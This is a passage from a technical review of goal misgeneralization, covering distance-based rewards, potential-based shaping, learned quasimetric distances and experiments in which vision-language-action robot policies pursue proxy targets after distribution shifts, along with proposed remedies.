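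In other tasks, the two sources of error are harder to separate. A new combination of familiar positions can produce an image unlike any in the recordings, so the encoder may fail before the model predicts anything.

Nam and colleagues also looked for a shortcut in the models' predictions. An expert at Push-T who is far from the block almost always moves toward it. A model can then predict the next image fairly well without using the action at all, by learning the average result of what the expert does:

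T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da.

To test for this, they kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. In all four original tasks, the prediction changed less where the expert's behavior was most predictable. Such a model may predict that every action leads toward the block, in which case a planner using it cannot choose an action that avoids the block.

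As a result, an agent could still go to the block after its goal has changed. Its planner would be comparing outcomes with the new goal and would only mispredict what its actions do, much like Skipper when it pursued infeasible targets, although the behavior could look like goal misgeneralization. The main results give prediction errors and success rates, so they do not show how often agents went to the old goal.

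A model may not need recordings of every possible combination of positions and actions, which would be impractical to collect. Nam and colleagues point out that each part of the next state may depend on only a few parts of the current one. For example, a puck's next position depends on the puck, the gripper and the action, but not on a lamp across the room. A model that has learned this relationship correctly can handle a new lamp position, provided that the recordings cover the relevant combinations of puck, gripper and action.

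## Distance-based rewards: calculation and experiment

A distance-based reward gives a robot feedback before it has ever reached its goal. Distances measured in a learned latent representation can mislead the robot because the representation may leave out the important object. Distances between positions avoid that problem, but many ignore walls, so they can be small when the goal is still many steps away.

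### A goal behind a wall

Suppose a robot's goal is two cells to its right, with a wall in between. To get around the wall, the robot has to go up four cells, right two and down four. The reward after each step is minus the Manhattan distance to the goal, which counts rows and columns and ignores walls. Over the ten steps of the detour, this distance is 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the robot takes the detour and then stays on the goal, it gets 0 at every later step. If it waits at the wall, it gets −2 at every step.

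With a discount factor γ, waiting is worth −2 / (1 − γ), and the detour is worth −(3 + 4γ + 5γ² + … + γ⁸).

| Discount factor | Waiting | Detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −20 | −23.6 | Waiting |
| 0.95 | −40 | −27.9 | Detour |

The detour becomes better than waiting at the wall when the discount factor rises above about 0.92. At 0.9, a robot that stops at the wall gets the highest possible score, so by Langosco and colleagues' criterion this is a faulty reward and not goal misgeneralization. The discount factor is not the only cause, because a different reward makes the detour better even at 0.9. With −1 for each step off the goal and 0 on it, the detour is worth −6.1 and waiting is worth −10.

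At 0.95, the detour is optimal, but a learner may never discover it. The reward gets worse on each of the first four steps. If the robot climbs two cells and comes back, it receives −3, −4, −3 and −2 instead of −2 four times, so training makes it less likely to try again. A robot that chose among four directions at random would follow the ten-step route about once in a million attempts. A policy that stays stuck behind the wall scores badly in training, so this is not goal misgeneralization either.

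### Learning straight-line distance from a correct reward

Now suppose the reward is correct, with −1 for each step off the goal, but the robot trains only in open rooms. Without walls, the fastest route to the goal also reduces the straight-line distance (on a grid, the Manhattan distance) at every step. The policy may learn to reduce this distance instead of to reach the goal. If so, when a wall later blocks the way, the robot walks up to it and stops.

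This robot has never had to go around anything, so it may lack the skill, which Shah and colleagues would call a capability failure. The case is clearer if the training rooms contain short walls. Suppose the robot must climb three cells to get around the longest one, so the detour takes eight steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the Manhattan distances on this detour add up to −17.2, which is better than −20 for waiting. A policy that minimizes discounted distance therefore goes around every wall in training, as the designer intended. If a new wall is one cell longer, the same policy stops in front of it. The robot can clearly climb one more cell, but the detour now scores worse than waiting under the proxy goal. This is goal misgeneralization, and it can occur without a distance-based reward.

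The calculation shows that training can leave this proxy in place, but not that networks tend to learn it. The closest evidence comes from *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which trained simulated robots with contrastive reinforcement learning and no distance-based reward. In one maze, a four-legged robot first had to move away from its goal to get around a wall. A critic (the network that scores actions) with four layers gave high scores near the starting point, apparently because that point was close to the goal in a straight line. A critic with 64 layers gave high scores along the route around the wall.

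The training experience also mattered. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained deep and shallow networks on the same stored experience. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when a deep agent had collected the experience, but both did poorly when a shallow agent had collected it. Changing the training method can also help. With eight layers, agents trained with the method in *ChronoSRL* (2026) reached the goal at least once in 98–99% of episodes in four mazes, compared with 39–81% for contrastive reinforcement learning.

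The shallow critic erred in the maze where it was trained, so this was incomplete learning, not a failure after a distribution shift. The error still suggests that straight-line distance is easier for a network to learn than a maze's layout, which is one reason to expect straight-line distance as a proxy.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds a bonus to the original reward to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), which is usually higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

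F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ_t γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

because the potential of every state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, or goes on forever with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s_0) remains. Every policy gets this same total from a given starting state, so the optimal policy does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee it without further knowledge of the environment.

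In the wall example, the potential could be minus the Manhattan distance or minus the number of steps on the shortest path. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bonuses are:

| Distance used | Waiting one step | First step of the detour | Total for waiting forever | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.2 | −0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortest path | 1.0 | 1.9 | 10 | 10 |

With either potential, both choices get the same total bonus, so under the −1 reward the detour still scores 3.9 higher. Shaping therefore avoids the faulty reward of the first example. The shortest-path potential also rewards the first step of the detour, but the Manhattan potential still penalizes it, so a learner using the Manhattan potential can get trapped as before.

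The guarantee covers only the optimal policy for the original reward. If that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the mistake. Shaping also does not ensure that training finds the optimal policy or that the agent avoids danger while it learns.

Shaping also does not distinguish the true goal from a proxy, because it changes every policy's return in a level by the same amount and so leaves each policy's regret unchanged. A level that is "non-distinguishing", in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, remains so. A robot that trains only among short walls could learn to minimize discounted distance even with a perfect shortest-path potential.

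### Shaping for an agent with a limited view

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared straight-line and shortest-path potentials in two grid games. Each map had 9 × 9 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners. In one game, a wall with a single opening crossed the map. In the other, lava replaced the wall, and stepping into the lava ended the episode without reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of cells, but the training program calculated the potentials from the full map.

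The researchers registered their comparisons in advance and trained ten agents in each condition for 3 million steps. The table gives the average success rate over training, where 1 is perfect.

| Game and view | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

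In the lava game, the shortest-path potential was clearly better than the straight-line one with both views. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Without shaping, the agent mainly struggled to find the opening. The shortest-path potential led it there, and 6% of final test episodes ran out of time before the agent crossed the lava line, compared with 23% for the straight-line potential.

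Shaping also made agents die more often early in training. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, including in lava, and it is negative everywhere else, so a step into lava earns a positive bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus is about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. Entering lava is never optimal, because reaching the goal earns the same total bonus plus the game's own reward, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this. Among agents with the 7 × 7 view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping.

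In the wall game with the smaller view, shaping did not help. Agents trained with the straight-line potential did significantly worse than agents trained without shaping. Three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned the task. One possible cause was the bonus for standing still, which is larger when the agent is further from the goal. In these failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding a constant to the potential, which turned the bonus into a penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the cause remains unknown.

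The experiment also included a simpler bonus, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which rewards progress but never penalizes moving away. An agent can collect it repeatedly by walking back and forth between two cells. The discounted total is about 2, more than the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either game.

These agents received no commands, and their goal was always in the same corner. No training map distinguished "reach the goal" from "reach the corner", whichever potential was used. The experiment therefore shows how a distance affects learning, but not what an agent would pursue if the goal moved.

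Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a more dramatic result from drone flight as evidence for the benefits of shortest-path distances. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report that the success rate at 9 meters per second was 0% with straight-line distance and 43.75% with shortest-path distance. Their reward is the decrease in shortest-path distance since the last step, clipped to a fixed range. It omits the discount factor, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not strictly apply. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also caution that the comparison did not separate the effect of the distance from that of the reward's form.

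### Two earlier remedies

Potential-based shaping with shortest paths requires a map during training. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, proposed a method that needs only the straight-line distance. The program runs the policy twice from the same start toward the same goal. It then treats the final state of each run as an "anti-goal" ḡ for the other. A run that ends on the goal earns 1, and any other run earns

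min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)].

In the wall example, suppose one run ends at the wall and the other ends k cells up the detour. The second run is 2 + k from the goal and k from the anti-goal, so its reward is −2 however far it climbs, and there is no longer a penalty for taking the detour. Once it passes over the top of the wall, its reward rises to 0. The program also leaves the run that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless it reached the goal or the two runs ended near each other. If the program always included that run, the policy could still learn to stop at the wall. The paper calls this reward self-balancing because it encourages progress toward the goal but discourages the policy from settling where its runs get stuck. When both runs reach the goal reliably, only the reward of 1 remains.

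In a maze where a simulated point had to reach its goal, training with the ordinary distance reward never succeeded, while training with the self-balancing reward succeeded in all five runs. Training with hindsight relabeling succeeded in only one of five, because the goals the agent reached by accident did not help it reach the commanded one.

Distance rewards can also trap agents in tasks without walls. In another task, the agent had to switch pixels on and off to copy a pattern. Early in training, switching a pixel on usually made the picture less like the target, so agents with the ordinary distance reward learned not to switch pixels at all. The self-balancing reward prevented this, and agents trained with hindsight relabeling also learned the task quickly.

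In long U-shaped mazes, the self-balancing method worked only if the researchers carefully chose how close together two runs had to end for both to count. The experiments also did not change the maze after training, so they show that the method can help an agent escape a trap during learning, but not that it protects against a proxy.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the distance measure itself. They treated states as points in a network and linked states that are one step apart. The Laplacian matrix of this network has eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i, and earlier methods used the eigenvector entries v_i[s] as the coordinates of state s. Distances between these coordinates can be misleading. In a corridor of three squares A, B and C, with all eigenvectors included, A is √2 from both B and C, although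 B is one step away and C is two.

Dividing each coordinate by √λ_i corrects the order, because the distance from A to B becomes 1 and the distance from A to C stays √2. If all eigenvectors are used, the new distance is proportional to the square root of the commute time, which is the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one state to the other and back.

The researchers used this distance as half of the reward in two grid worlds and two continuous environments. Agents reached the same performance in less than half the steps they needed with the unscaled coordinates. This is another result that Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite to support distances that account for obstacles. But the bonus was just the negative distance, which can change the optimal policy. Commute time is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent that pushing a box into a corner is easy but getting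 it out is impossible.

### Learning distances in steps

A program can also learn temporal distances from recorded trajectories. The number of steps a trajectory takes between two states is an upper bound on the minimum number. If one trajectory takes 14 steps between two squares and another takes 10, the true distance is at most 10. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022) use this bound in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They train a network to give each state a code, so that the distances between codes match the recorded step counts, with an extra penalty for exceeding them. The learned distance can then serve as a shaping potential.

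This distance is the same in both directions and approximates the number of steps in the shorter direction. If the last push into a corner takes one step, the network may therefore estimate that the way out also takes one step. An agent that relied on this distance could choose a target it cannot reach.

A quasimetric avoids this problem because it can differ by direction. It still has to satisfy the triangle inequality,

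d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

which means that going through an intermediate state w can never be shorter than the best route. As *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains, the length of the shortest path is exactly minus the optimal value if actions have fixed results, every step costs 1 and there is no discounting.

Learned distances are not always shortest-path distances. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning recovers the distance for the policy that collected the data, which may have taken long routes. According to *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025), earlier quasimetric methods find shortest paths but fail when outcomes are random or the data come from poor policies.

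A distance can satisfy the triangle inequality and still be inaccurate. Some networks satisfy the inequality by design, and *NFTR* (2026) points out that they do so even before training. Manhattan distance also satisfies it, even when a wall makes the actual path longer, so the inequality cannot rule out a straight-line proxy.

### From near goals to far ones

The triangle inequality can still help a policy reach goals that are further away than any it practiced. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this ability horizon generalization. They link it to planning invariance, which means that a policy takes the same action when commanded to reach a distant goal as when commanded to reach a waypoint on the way:

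π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

Suppose a policy acts optimally for every goal less than c steps away. A goal less than 2c steps away has a waypoint about halfway along the shortest path, and the policy already acts optimally for that waypoint. If the policy is planning-invariant, its action for the goal is optimal too. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c, 8c and eventually the whole maze. Myers and colleagues prove the result for policies that choose the action with the smallest quasimetric distance to the goal.

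The theorem has demanding conditions. The policy must master nearby goals from every starting state, the training region must include every state the policy will need, and the dynamics must stay the same. Planning invariance alone is not enough, because a policy that acts at random also satisfies it by ignoring both waypoints and goals.

Real policies make errors at each doubling, so Myers and colleagues measure the fraction η of the success rate that remains when the distance doubles. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for contrastive methods that use straight-line distance between learned codes and about 0.8 for a method with a quasimetric network. If a policy always reaches goals up to 10 meters away and η stays constant, its success rate at 80 meters is 51% with η = 0.8 and 13% with η = 0.5.

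The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 meters away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalized better than others, but none perfectly. In a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, the quasimetric network again generalized better than the standard one. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) similarly states that a later quasimetric method improves horizon generalization but can be sensitive when its assumptions about distance do not fit the task.

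Agents can sometimes reach goals farther away than those in training without a quasimetric. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents in a U-shaped maze on start-goal pairs at most 3 units apart. Agents with four-layer networks reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while those with 64-layer networks sometimes reached the most distant one.

Both experiments report success rates but not where the robots went when they failed. Horizon generalization makes a policy better at reaching distant goals, but this would reduce goal misgeneralization only if the policy had been pursuing nearer goals instead.

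### When a learned distance goes out of date

Distances used only to calculate training rewards cannot go out of date after training, because the policy no longer receives them. But if a policy chooses actions by comparing learned distances, a change in the maze can mislead it. The effect depends on the change:

| Change after training | True distances | Likely behavior with the old distances |
|---|---|---|
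| New goal in a familiar area | Unchanged | Reaches the goal |
| New wall across the route | Some increase | Heads for the wall and may get stuck |
| New opening in a wall | Some decrease | Takes an unnecessarily long route |
| Robot moves at half speed | All double | Takes the same route |
| Corridor becomes one-way | Some increase in one direction | May try to go the wrong way |

A new opening is less harmful than a new wall because the recorded routes still work. Their step counts remain upper bounds on the shortest distance, which may now be smaller. A new wall can make these bounds false. Moving at half speed does no harm in this example because it doubles all distances and leaves their order unchanged. If the robot slowed down on only one kind of floor, the order could change and the old route might no longer be best.

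*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a fixed layout and with new walls. In the first experiment, a point had to move between two rooms, but no recorded trajectory went through the door. HILP, a method that learns a code for each state so that the distance between codes reflects the number of steps between states, succeeded in 100% of attempts. Four goal-conditioned methods without such codes succeeded in 8–26%. The learned distance apparently allowed HILP to combine trajectories from the two rooms.

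In the second experiment, the researchers recorded random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes and tested the agents in new ones. The agents received an image of the whole maze, so they could see the new walls. HILP and the four other methods had succeeded in 97–100% of attempts in a single fixed maze, but they did much worse in new mazes. For agents trained on five mazes, success fell as the layouts became less like the training ones. A planner that predicted the results of its actions generalized best. It used an ordinary latent distance to compare the predicted outcomes with the goal, so its advantage probably came from predicting movement near walls rather than from a better distance measure. It was also about 100 times slower than the ordinary goal-conditioned policy.

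These results suggest that a learned distance can work very well in one layout without encoding a general rule for walls. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes freeing even a single grid cell as a major distribution shift. One response is to keep the map separate from the policy. In *Learning to Execute* (2021), the policy receives a complete plan instead of only a goal. If an obstacle moves, the designer can update the planner's rough model and generate a new plan without retraining the policy.

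A robot that follows outdated distances into a new wall may look as if it has learned a straight-line proxy. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by correcting the distances for the new maze, but only if the policy compares distances as it acts. If the policy is a separate network, the experimenter can instead command a series of waypoints around the wall. Reaching them all would show that the robot has the necessary movement skills, but not why it stopped when given only the final goal.

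## Tests of large robot policies given instructions or target images

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack". Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues explain in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) that developers build it on a network that has already learned to relate images and text. They then train it to predict the movements in recordings of robots at work. In many VLAs, a second network, the action expert, turns the first network's output into movements.

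A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a goal-conditioned policy because the instruction it receives specifies its goal. Most VLAs learn by imitation, without rewards, so experiments on them test goal conditioning more than reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a reward function, but the definitions by Shah and colleagues and by Starace also cover policies trained by imitation.

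A vision-language-action model (VLA) can learn to ignore the instruction if each scene in its training recordings came with only one task, because it can infer the task from the scene. It can also learn to ignore where an object is if that object was always in the same place in the recordings. The instruction then triggers a memorized movement, and the arm goes to that place even if the object has moved. The experiments below all took place in simulators or laboratories, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they affect robots in everyday use.

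### Inferring the task from the scene

Many VLAs learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on it. When told in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different parts of the collection.

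Xing and colleagues attribute the problem to fragmentation of the data. The collection consists of sub-datasets that different groups recorded independently. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. The background or camera angle therefore indicates which sub-dataset an episode comes from, which greatly narrows down the possible tasks.

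For a task u and an irrelevant feature v, such as the camera angle, the paper measures this connection by the normalized mutual information

2 I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)],

which is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or camera angles in common, it equals 4 / (C + 4). Here C adds up the entropies of the task and the camera angle within each sub-dataset, in bits, assuming that the two are independent there. With one task and one angle per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33.

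Overlap between sub-datasets also weakens the connection. The paper derives an upper bound that falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and angles, but this bound is too low because the proportions also matter. Suppose task A and angle X each make up 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other, with task B and angle Y making up the rest. The two sub-datasets overlap completely, yet the normalized mutual information of the mixture is 0.32.

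To test the explanation, Xing and colleagues trained three models in the LIBERO simulator: Diffusion Policy, which takes no instruction, and two VLAs, MiniVLA and π0. Each model learned from two sub-datasets with different camera angles and different starting positions for a bowl. It was then tested with the camera angles from one sub-dataset and the bowl positions from the other. When the sub-datasets had little internal variety or differed greatly from each other, the models relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded. As variety increased, the models began to rely less on the camera angle before they first succeeded, so success rates alone would not have shown this change.

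More variety did not always help. MiniVLA's success on swapped combinations fell to zero when the researchers gave each of ten tasks its own camera angle instead of using two angles, because the extra angles made the task easier to guess from the image.

These scenes contained only one bowl, so a robot that took the shortcut reached for an empty spot. A test on a real arm is better evidence of a wrong goal, because both objects were on the table. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all seen from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all seen from the right. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. Human judges gave each trial 1 point if the robot clearly went for the wrong object, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.6, and the robot succeeded in 20% of trials.

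The training data are only one cause of this behavior. Gerigk and colleagues repeated the camera-angle test with several VLAs trained on the same two tasks. They reported success separately from the shortcut rate, which is the share of swapped episodes in which the robot attempted the task that matched the camera angle. They identified the attempted task by where the gripper first closed. The table gives average percentages over three training runs, with 40 episodes per run for each combination of task and angle.

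| Model | Success, familiar combinations | Success, swapped | Shortcut rate, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |

SmolVLA did almost as badly as the other three models on swapped combinations, but it never took the shortcut. Its failures look like lost capability, while the others consistently went for the wrong target. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's vision-language network with the one in π0, the model became more prone to the shortcut than any other version of SmolVLA they tested. In the models they examined more closely, visual information pushed the network toward the wrong task in its early layers. SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to correct this, but π0's did so only weakly or not at all.

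In a second simulator, the robot had to put a cube on the left or right mat, and in training the background color matched the correct side. Both mats were always present, so the robot could have completed either task. When the background colors were swapped, four of five models attempted the task that matched the background in every episode.

### One scene, several instructions

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot's actions depend on the instruction or only on the scene. They used ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene. Six of them involve putting an object somewhere, such as the wine bottle on the rack or the bowl on the stove. The researchers combined familiar objects and destinations into five new tasks, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove, and tested four published models without further training.

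Success rates were 89–97% on the six familiar tasks and 2–51% on the new ones. The researchers also recorded which task the robot completed first. The table gives percentages of 750 trials per model.

| Model | Instructed task | Familiar task, same object | Familiar task, same destination | Other familiar task | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 | 0.5 | 38.1 |
| π0.5 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
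| π0-FAST | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 33.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 | 1.9 | 31.3 |

In 58–84% of the trials where a model failed at the instructed task, it completed a familiar task instead. For example, π0.5 picked up the wine bottle as instructed but put it on the rack. These trials are strong evidence of goal misgeneralization, because the robot carried out the wrong task from start to finish. In the trials where the robot completed no task, it may have lost its competence, and in some it failed to grasp the object.

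When the models were given an unfamiliar instruction, 97–100% of the familiar tasks they completed shared an object or destination with it. Tasks picked at random from the ten familiar ones would have done so only about a quarter of the time, so the models were not ignoring the instruction. They seem to have treated an unfamiliar command as a similar familiar one.

Yang and colleagues also built a simpler test with four cubes and four plates. In all demonstrations, the robot put each cube on the plate of the same color. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 99–100% of trials with these combinations but in 1–8% of trials with the twelve mismatched ones. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colors and 9 of 60 with mismatched colors. In one failure, it correctly picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

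Zhou and colleagues' measure of how much information a command adds to the current state helps explain this error. At the start of a demonstration, the instruction provides 2 bits of information about which of four cubes to pick up. Once the robot holds the blue cube, the instruction adds no information about which plate to use, because the cube's color already determines it. A policy can therefore fit every demonstration by using the instruction for the first half of the task and the image for the second.

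### Going to where the object used to be

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five LIBERO tasks, left the instruction unchanged, and recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper. Five of the models closed it at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42.

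Either shortcut could explain this result, because the scene's usual target and the object's usual training position were the same place. In a second test, the researchers therefore kept the scene but asked for a different object, choosing scenes where that object was not in its usual training position. The scene's usual target, the requested object's usual training position and its current position were then three different places.

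| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old position | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly followed the scene, while the π models mostly went to the place they associated with the instruction. That place served as a proxy, as the corner did for the cheese-seeking mouse, except that each instruction had its own place.

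SmolVLA never took the camera-angle shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, but it took a different one in most of these episodes by following the scene.

Zhang and colleagues then examined attention in π0.5. When they moved an object, attention from the words naming it shifted to its new position. On average, this attention was 6.4 times as strong on the moved object as on the image as a whole, whereas in π0 it was slightly below the image average.

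In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movements by two routes. It can influence how the network processes the image, which the action expert then uses, or the action expert can read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn in 200 episodes with swapped objects. Under a strict count that excluded ambiguous cases, the normal model reached the requested object 29 times. It did so 64 times with the direct route blocked and never with the image route blocked. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, with 199 successful reaches out of 200. Training did little to favor one route over the other, because both led to the same place.

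Blocking the direct route raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81 out of 200 without retraining. This is good evidence that the model already had some of the skill it needed, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. It is less clear whether the arm pursued the wrong goal or had a false belief about where the object was. π0 may have failed to locate the object. A false belief explains π0.5's behavior less convincingly, because the object's new position was already influencing its movements.

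### Choosing an object and handling it

Where a gripper first closes shows which object the robot chose, but not whether it could have finished the task. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the choice of object and the later steps separately. They used ACT, a type of policy that learns a single task by imitation and takes no instruction. The robot had to put an object into a container, whose position was fixed in one task and varied in the other. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations without distractors. The researchers then added objects and containers that resembled the right ones in color, shape or neither.

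They divided success into three parts:

P(success) = P(pick) × P(lift | pick) × P(place | pick, lift).

Each result combines 600 trials. Without distractors, the policies succeeded in 98.5% of trials on the first task and 99.7% on the second. When the second task included three extra objects of the right color, the robot chose the correct object only 39.2% of the time; random choice would give 25%. But when it chose correctly, it lifted the object in 93.8% of cases, and it placed 95.5% of the lifted objects correctly. Overall success was therefore about 35%.

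Two extra containers of the right shape had the opposite effect. The robot picked the correct object 97.5% of the time, but the share of lifted objects it placed correctly fell to 33.9%. At least for the objects in this study, color mattered most when the robot chose an object, and shape mattered most when it chose a container.

These measurements are better evidence of goal misgeneralization than a success rate because they show that the policy kept much of its skill after the change. They are not conclusive, since a failed pick could also be a missed grasp at the correct object. A separate test with cups addressed this problem. The policy also received a small picture of the target, cropped from a camera image. When the researchers replaced this picture with one of a distractor, the rate at which the robot chose the distractor rose from 0–1% to 35–91%. The robot could therefore pick up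 the other cup, and the picture influenced which cup it chose.

None of these experiments gave a large policy a target image, though this test came closest. Its picture showed what the object looked like but not where it should end up. The test therefore cannot show whether a policy given a picture of the whole finished scene would match the robot's position in the picture instead of the object's.

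Chavan and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 231 recordings of a procedure for handling medical instruments. In two of the five steps they tested, the correct choice between two destinations depended on the instrument's condition. Without the visual highlight it had received in training, the model chose correctly in 5 of 10 trials of these two steps, no better than guessing, but completed all 15 trials of the other three. With the highlight, it succeeded in all 25 trials. The errors were again in choosing a target rather than in moving, although ten trials is a small sample.

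### What the remedies changed

The table compares results under distribution shift before and after several remedies. Only some of the studies recorded which target the robot chose.

| Remedy | Test | Choice of target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third object seen from both cameras | π0, real arm, swapped cameras | Shortcut score 0.6 → 0 | 20% → 75% |
| Generated images from the other camera | π0, real arm, swapped cameras | Shortcut score 0.6 → 0.15 | 20% → 55% |
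| Distractors pasted into training images | ACT, simulator, varying container position | Not reported | 14% → 64% |
| Task scrubbing | π0, simulator, swapped camera angles | Shortcut rate 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Counterfactual instructions | π0.5, real arm, new color combinations | Not reported | 15% → 72% |
| Pathway-separated guidance | π0.5, simulator, moved objects | Correct object 22% → 53% | 17% → 41% |
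| Attention masks | π0.5, simulator, distractors, four tasks | Not reported | 46–61% → 73–88% |

For the first remedy, Xing and colleagues only added demonstrations of moving a third object, seen from both cameras. This worked even though the training data still had no demonstrations from the swapped camera of moving the tissue bag or the snack bag. If the third object was the target in half of each camera's demonstrations, the normalized mutual information between target and camera would fall from 1 to 0.4.

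Pasting distractors into the training images raised ACT's success rate to 100% when the container was fixed, but only to 64% when its position varied. Chavan and colleagues raised the 64% to 88.5% by adding pictures of the targets and training the network to attend to the relevant object. On a real arm, the same combination succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on one task and 12 of 20 on the other, while the standard policy failed in all 40.

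Gerigk and colleagues introduced task scrubbing, which changes the training instead of the data. A small extra network learns to identify the task from the image features, while training alters those features to make the task harder to identify. The instruction then becomes the more reliable guide to the task. With π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs. The third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. The method also needs task labels, and the researchers tested it with only two tasks at a time.

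Counterfactual instructions address the cubes and plates more directly. Yang and colleagues' method, CRAFT, keeps a recorded image but changes the instruction, for example from "blue plate" to "green plate". No demonstration shows the right movement for that image and the new instruction, so CRAFT extracts a description of the required skill from the two. It then uses this description to predict the movement in another recording, where the robot did place a cube on the green plate. Training corrects the description until the prediction is right. Unlike hindsight relabeling, which changes the goal to fit what the robot did, CRAFT changes the goal first and then looks for a suitable action in another recording.

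In the simulated version of this test, CRAFT raised success on new combinations from 8% to 84% for π0.5, from 3% to 64% for π0 and from 1% to 72% for GR00T N1.7. When the robot also had to press a colored button, success fell to 32–63%, compared with 0–1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that the demonstrations include every individual skill.

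Pathway-separated guidance, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, needs no retraining. At each stage of generating a movement, π0.5 predicts a velocity v, which the method replaces with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d.

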